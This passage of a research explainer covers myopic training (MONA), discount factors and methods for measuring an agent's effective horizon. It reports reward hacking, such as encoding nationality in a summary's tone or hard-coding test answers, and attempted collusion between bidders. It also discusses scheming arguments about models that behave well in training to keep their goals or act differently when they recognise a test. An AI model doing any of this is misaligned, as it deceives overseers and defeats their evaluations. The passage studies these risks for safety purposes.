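The first two rows come from the original team's released data, so they are not an independent replication. For the last row, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to hack it, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety.

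The coding result also depends on how the grading model scores tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why a one-step agent wouldn't write easy tests anyway, since they are just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the grading model probably also gave higher scores to thorough tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive for the multi-step hack, but the honest action still has to score at least slightly better on its own step. Lindner expects human overseers to have a similar mild preference, which seems plausible when a scheme looks strange but less so when it looks ordinary.

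MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding environment, some models wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They also built an auction environment where they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried collusion but never settled on it, so this environment could not show whether MONA helps.

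### Approval that brings the long horizon back

MONA's advantage disappears if approval depends on what actually happens next. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the grader's judgement with the result of a loan decision, which a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned a two-step hack in which it hinted at nationality through the tone of its summary and the frozen copy responded to the hint.

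The designer has to choose how closely to tie approval to outcomes. Under the most cautious rule, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Under a looser rule, they predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. Under the loosest rule, they wait for the real outcome and reward the action accordingly, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect looser rules to allow better performance but provide less safety, though they leave most of this range untested.

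Approval based only on predicted outcomes can still reward long-term planning. Filan describes an objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a reader decides whether to approve each paragraph by imagining the finished book. If the reader fails to notice that the book is turning into propaganda, or likes it because it will sell, approval rewards each step of a long plan. The AI then has a reason to work out which futures the reader will like. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies mainly to plans that an overseer can imagine and misjudge.

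### An outer loop that selects for patience

An earlier experiment showed that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

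Each defection adds ½ to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects earns −½ per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. A myopic agent should defect, and a simple policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 did.

The researchers then added population-based training without changing the learners' own objective. This outer loop runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards, so the outer loop copied them, and many populations came to cooperate more often than they defected. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more common.

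The effect can occur without a longer view, since it also appeared when the outer loop judged learners on a single round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperation is correlated with high reward. Q-learning with γ = 0 can make the same mistake without any outer loop. If the agent mostly repeats its last action, its estimates mainly reflect rewards of 0 for cooperating again and −½ for defecting again, which hides the immediate gain from switching to defection. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

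As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next to arrive. Cooperation fell to near its original level in most settings but still reached 20% in some small populations. The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further.

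These learners were tiny, and their environment was built to expose the effect. More recent evidence suggests that, without such an outer loop, the reward's horizon does shape behaviour. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with several reward schemes. Rewarding each step for immediate progress produced behaviour closest to a rule that looks one step ahead, while rewarding final outcomes produced behaviour closest to full planning.

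Outer loops can also be informal. Carlsmith points out that researchers who try many training methods and keep the best are selecting among agents, though this selection pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from training itself. A designer who tunes a myopic agent by its long-run results should still expect some selection for patience.

### Goals that outlast the episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designer has in mind, such as one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pushes the model to optimise consequences. The two can differ. For example, training a language model to predict the next token also rewards computation that helps with later tokens, so the incentivised episode is longer than one token.

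A goal is "beyond-episode" if it concerns consequences after the incentivised episode. A model whose only goal is reward within the episode has no reason to join a scheme whose benefits come after it ends. If any takeover would need at least six months, a model of this kind with shorter episodes would not help with it, and might even report it for a reward.

There is some evidence that training can produce reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training followed the grader's preferences more. This does not establish that they seek reward only within the current episode.

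In one of the two ways Carlsmith describes, a model might acquire a beyond-episode goal simply because goals don't usually come with time limits. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes may still have the goal of getting a problem solved after the five minutes are up. Training discourages such a goal only when it reduces reward, as it would if the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve the problem.

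Alternatively, training might favour a long-term goal because of its side effects. A model with the wrong short-term goal pursues it openly and loses reward. If the same model cared about the distant future, it would have a reason to behave well in training so that training didn't change its goal, and it would earn more reward. Both routes rest on arguments about what training is likely to find, not on a direct demonstration like the one Krueger and colleagues gave for outer loops.

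*Open Problems with Myopia* adds cases where an agent cares only about its present reward and still behaves as if it were patient. They are thought experiments, most of them variations on the button:

| What changes | When a myopic agent acts as if patient |
|---|---|
| The agent expects its predecessor to reason as it does | It leaves the button alone, because agents that all refrain get 0 each and agents that all press get −9 |
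| The button costs 10 to every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know its own step | It leaves the button alone if it sees more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000 |
| A second button costs the agent 1 and gives its predecessor 10 | It presses the second button if it thinks its predecessor creates only agents that would |
| The agent has a different goal, such as never pressing the button | It leaves the button alone for the sake of that goal |

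The first case requires an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about a choice already made. Ordinary policy-gradient training penalizes that reasoning whenever it lowers reward, so the reasoning seems more likely to persist in situations not covered by training. The last case shows why "myopic" is not a complete safety specification: for any sequence of actions, some short-term goal would produce it. A language model could also imitate a person or fictional character with long-term aims. This possibility also rests on argument here.

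An agent that starts out myopic may not stay that way once it is in use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that if one copy of a model picks up an ambitious long-term goal, it could pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. It also warns that small bribes may be enough to sway agents that want only a quick reward.

### What a short horizon costs

Current practice mostly favors long horizons. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that language agents trained on rewards a program can verify are typically set up like reasoning models, with γ = 1 and a single final reward. Agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an early action in such a task often proves useful only much later. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) gives the example of a tool-use test in which early turns change the files that later turns depend on.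 A purely myopic agent gets no credit for preparing those files correctly, and a MONA agent gets credit only if its overseer sees why that preparation matters.

The loss is smaller when someone can measure the value of a single step. *ECHO* (2026) trained language agents to ask questions and credited each turn for how useful its information was. By the end of training, the agents resolved 70.1% of episodes, compared with 1.8% for a method that credited only whole runs. But information gain is unusually easy to score. In a 500-step task, an overseer that misjudges 1% of steps gives about five wrong signals per run. Longer steps require fewer judgements but give the agent more opportunity to hack the reward within each step.

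Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost always get less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, and a human overseer probably would not have approved it. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, mainly because those systems were weak and the stakes were low. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that advice needs to be reconsidered.

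An AI with a short horizon can still do long-term work. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares only about its supervisor's immediate reaction and proposes one step at a time towards earning a billion dollars legally. If the supervisor can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI earns the most reward by proposing steps that work. If the supervisor is easy to fool, the AI will probably propose plans that look good but fail, which are less dangerous than plans designed for a takeover. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* applies a similar idea to questions that take years to settle. The model predicts what it will predict at the next date and is scored against that later prediction. Only the last prediction is scored against the true outcome. This resembles the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of the current state using the estimated value of the next one.

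Carlsmith acknowledges several weaknesses in relying on short-horizon AI. The most important tasks may be too hard to check, developers may try to give a model a short-term goal and fail, and someone could easily turn a capable short-term agent into a long-term one. Companies may also find that agents trained directly on long-term results work better.

The other drawback is indifference to delayed harm. Lowering γ moderately can make an agent more careful when the danger comes before the reward, but at γ = 0 the agent ignores even a fall on the next step. Developers usually want a model to take delayed harm into account. As Carlsmith notes, they want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years.

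With MONA, only the overseer can account for later harm. Suppose nobody knows that the robot's shortcut cracks the axle. A patient learner can learn to avoid the shortcut after enough breakdowns. A MONA robot keeps taking the shortcut, because a breakdown 500 rounds later never lowers the score of the action that caused it. Training does not distinguish unforeseen harms from unforeseen schemes, so blocking the schemes also keeps the robot from learning to avoid the harms.

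Engineers can partly make up for this by studying breakdown records and changing what they approve. The robots will keep cracking axles until a person understands why the breakdowns happen, because only then can those outcomes influence training again.

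## Testing which horizon a trained agent acts on

A trained agent may act on a different horizon from the one implied by the discount factor in its training code. The code may omit discount weights or mishandle time limits, or an outer loop may select for longer horizons. An agent trained at γ = 0.999 can also fail to learn what effects its actions have hundreds of steps later. Anyone who has to approve the agent therefore needs to measure its horizon from its choices.

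### A choice between early and late rewards

The simplest test offers the agent a reward of 1 now or a larger reward M after n steps. The tester lengthens the delay until the agent picks each option equally often. At that point 1 = γⁿM, so

γ = (1/M)^(1/n).

Indifference between 1 now and 2 in 10 steps implies a γ of about 0.93, an effective horizon of 15 steps.

Testing at a single delay gives a value of γ even if the agent doesn't discount at a constant rate, so the tester should repeat the test at several delays. The table shows how large the delayed reward must be for three kinds of agent to value it as much as a reward of 1 now.

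| Delay in steps | Constant γ = 0.933 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | Full weight for 30 steps, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 32 | 6 | no amount is enough |
| 100 | about 1,000 | 11 | no amount is enough |

At 10 steps the first two agents look identical, but at 100 steps the hyperbolic agent gives a reward about 90 times as much weight as the other does. The agent with a cut-off seems perfectly patient in any test shorter than 30 steps. Real agents can be less regular than any of these. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats discounting a consequence and failing to consider it as separate mechanisms, and notes that an agent may look one step ahead on some decisions and further on others. A fixed discount factor can't describe an agent whose horizon varies in this way.

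Several things can make a patient agent look impatient:

- **Repetition.** If the agent chooses again as soon as it is paid, 1 after one step beats 2 after ten steps even without discounting, because it earns 1 per step instead of 0.2. Both options should take the same total time.
- **Risk while waiting.** An agent with γ = 0.99 that expects a 1% chance of breaking down on each step chooses as if γ were 0.98.
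- **The value of larger rewards.** If the agent values a reward of x at √x, indifference between 1 now and 2 in 10 steps implies a γ of 0.966, not 0.933. More delays don't reveal this, because the implied rate stays constant.

The tester can avoid the last problem by varying probabilities instead of amounts. The agent chooses between a chance p of a prize now and the same prize for certain in n steps. The prize's value cancels, so an agent that maximises expected discounted value is indifferent when p = γⁿ.

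The agent's own task can also serve as the test. For the canal robot, the two routes score the same when γ = 1/(1+p), where p is the chance of sinking per towpath round. If a robot knows p and takes the pavement at p = 5% but the towpath at p = 4%, it acts on a γ between 0.952 and 0.962.

### Why behaviour can fit every discount factor

That calculation assumes that the robot's reward counts only parcels. Suppose a tester sees a robot that always takes the pavement when p is 2%. The robot may have γ = 0.99 and no extra penalty for sinking, or it may have γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 50 parcels for sinking, since any penalty above 41 keeps it off the towpath. These two robots behave identically at the canal, but they differ when a shortcut earns one extra parcel and breaks the axle 100 rounds later. The lost deliveries are worth 37 parcels to the first robot and 0.0003 to the second, so only the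 second takes the shortcut.

Economists have studied this problem in dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. The usual model lets choices vary at random. In state s the agent picks action a with probability π(a|s), proportional to e^Q(s,a), where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s,a).

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. If V = 0 in every state, then Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s), and V(s) = ln Σ π(a|s) = ln 1 = 0, as assumed. Because γ multiplies only V, which is zero, every γ fits equally well, however much data the tester has.

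For any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some rewards explain the observed choices exactly. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) traces this general result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Because the choices alone don't determine the discount factor, researchers often assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

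### Assumptions that narrow it down

To infer γ from behaviour, the tester has to know something about the rewards. One useful assumption is that some change affects future rewards but not present ones, such as an announced rise in next year's repair costs. If the agent reacts today, it must give next year some weight. Abbring and Daljord show that this assumption usually narrows γ to a finite set of values (excluding those near 1) rather than a single one. Several values can remain possible even when the tester knows every reward. For example, Grand-Clément and Petrik's three-action planner picks action 1 at γ = 0.1 and at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.4. In problems where the agent decides when to stop or renew something, the assumption gives a single value.

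*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) shows that assumptions about the shape of the rewards, such as monotonicity (more of something is never worse) or concavity (each extra unit adds less), also produce equations and inequalities that γ must satisfy. All of these results also need assumptions about the randomness in the choices.

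An approaching end date is another source of information. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a firm that can repair a machine. Without a repair, the chance that the machine is worn in the next period is 0.25 if it is in good condition now and 0.75 if it is already worn. A repair lowers that chance by 0.2.

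| Date | Chance of repair, good machine | Chance of repair, worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

The immediate costs and benefits are the same at every date, so they drop out when the tester compares dates.

1. Take the log odds of repair, ln(p/(1−p)), for a good machine. Date 1 minus date 2 is −0.106, and date 2 minus date 3 is −0.305.
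2. Each difference equals γ times the effect of repair times a change in the value of the future. With two dates that change is unknown, so any γ fits.
3. A third date links the two changes through the Bellman equation. Let h be −ln(1−p) for a worn machine minus the same quantity for a good one. It falls by 0.102 from date 3 back to date 2.
4. The result is −0.106 = γ[(−0.2)(−0.102) + 0.5(−0.305)], where 0.5 is the extra chance that an unrepaired machine will be worn if it is worn now. Hence γ = 0.80.

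A tester can borrow this design by telling an agent when its task will end and recording how its choices change as the date approaches. If they don't change, the tester learns nothing from this method. The method also needs a lot of data. In one of Liu and Lin's more informative simulations, with a true factor of 0.8, the typical error was still 0.055 after a million runs. With an error that large, a tester could not distinguish a factor of 0.95 from one of 0.999.

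### Learning rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem because it infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour and usually assumes a value for γ. If an algorithm assumes γ = 0.9 when applied to the patient canal robot's behaviour, it will infer a penalty for sinking that is not in the robot's reward function.

Even with the right γ, the reward is ambiguous because adding γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to it, for any function h of the state, leaves behaviour unchanged. Rawat and Rust stress that two rewards that differ in this way can lead to different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for any behavioural model with this ambiguity, assuming the wrong γ can yield a reward whose optimal policies are wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*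 (2024) concludes that the inverse reinforcement learning problem is "highly sensitive to many plausible forms of misspecification."

More varied observations help. If γ is known, watching an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its rewards up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. It gives two algorithms that recover a shared reward and a factor for each expert. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also learns the reward and the factor together, but its aim is to predict the expert well from limited data. With little data, a shorter horizon gives rewards that generalise better, so the factor that predicts an expert best may be lower than the expert's own.

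Testing is also harder when the expert does not discount geometrically, as people often do not. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes three ways of acting on such preferences. In its example, an agent with weights 1/(1+t) prefers to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but once it has the membership it would rather go home. This is the same kind of reversal as the robot's skipped brake check. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees the reversal and never buys. A tester who watches only the purchase can't tell the resolute agent from the naive one.

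Skalse and Abate then ask whether someone could learn the rewards of such an agent and plan for it with a constant γ. Let d(t) be the agent's weight on a reward t steps away. If d(1)/d(0) differs from γ, then in almost any task that is sure to end, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ. For the gym-goer, this ratio is ½. Unlimited data does not remove the ambiguity, so a designer who learns rewards from people and then plans with γ = 0.99 needs other evidence about what those people want.

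### What language models choose

Researchers have mostly measured time preference in language models by asking about money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the amount at which the model was indifferent between the two options, then fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these estimates. Only the hyperbolic curve closely matched GPT-4o's choices. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability.

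The shape of the curve does not support the paper's inference that larger models place considerable weight on the future. At 60 months, a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month gives a weight of 1.6%, while an exponential curve with γ = 0.99 per month gives 55%. The main analysis also left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so it can't show how common consistent discounting is.

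In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured how steeply models discount delayed payments, using a 27-question test designed for people. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a payment loses half its value after a delay of about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

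They also gave 30 models 960 investment prompts, many with a deadline. The choice was between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. On those prompts, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, picked the ten-year option about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. The size of the reward made almost no difference. Only leading commercial models of the time, including the Claude family and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

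Many models may have no stable discount factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the premium for waiting, and found that most models' choices did not follow the expected pattern, in which a larger premium or a shorter delay makes waiting more likely. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a model that preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but did not prefer 16 cents in one week to the 20 cents. If that discount compounds over a year, a dollar received at the end of the year is worth 2 to 6 cents now, whereas hyperbolic discounting with a k of 0.005 per day makes it worth 35 cents.

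### What stated preferences leave out

In these studies the model never receives the money or waits for it. It may be giving advice, or repeating what people usually say. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes economists' distinction between stated preferences and those revealed by choices and applies it to language models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the gap between the two depends on how researchers ask. Even a sincere answer about dollars and months is weak evidence of how a coding agent weighs a fault that will appear 400 actions later.

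Some designs come closer to testing what an agent does. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, but the study compared kinds of task rather than delays. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. The agent can take the smaller reward at any step, so the test shows both whether it says it will wait and whether it does. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a repeated donation game with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more at higher factors, especially those built for reasoning. This suggests that models can act on a horizon they are given, but it doesn't show which horizon they use when none is specified.

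A more direct test would put the trade-off inside the agent's ordinary work. For example, a coding agent could save effort by skipping a check, but the resulting fault would appear 10, 100 or 1,000 actions later. If the agent predicts the fault and skips the check only when the delay is long, that is evidence of a short horizon. Runs in which the fault appears immediately would show whether the agent acts to avoid such faults at all.

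### Running long enough to see late harm

A tester can also look for harm directly, without estimating γ, by running the agent for longer than the longest known delay between an action and the harm it causes, and counting late violations the same as early ones.

The delay starts at the decision, so a run must be long enough to cover the latest possible decision plus the delay. If the delivery robot could take the axle-cracking shortcut in any of its first 1,000 rounds, and the axle breaks 500 rounds later, each run needs at least 1,500 rounds. Ten thousand runs of 400 rounds would show no broken axles even if every robot took the shortcut in round 1. Inspecting axles for cracks would allow shorter runs, but testers would need to know in advance to look for cracks.

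A clean result still leaves room for failures. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none in N runs is (1−p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

| Runs | Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
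| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% |

After 300 clean runs, a fleet of 1,000 robots could still have about ten failures. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, or 45 million rounds at 1,500 rounds each. This is feasible in a simulator, but it has to include axle wear.

The limit applies only to the agent and conditions tested. Runs that share the same map and weather provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. An agent that recognises the test may behave differently outside it. Retraining produces a new agent, so the limit does not carry over. If a tester trains ten agents and none takes the shortcut, up to 26% of agents from the same training process could still take it, at 95% confidence.

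The reported result should include the run length, because a failure count covers only the rounds that were run. For example, a report could state "No failures in 3,000 runs of 1,500 rounds, so at most 0.1% per run at 95% confidence." Readers can then see that the agent was not tested beyond round 1,500.
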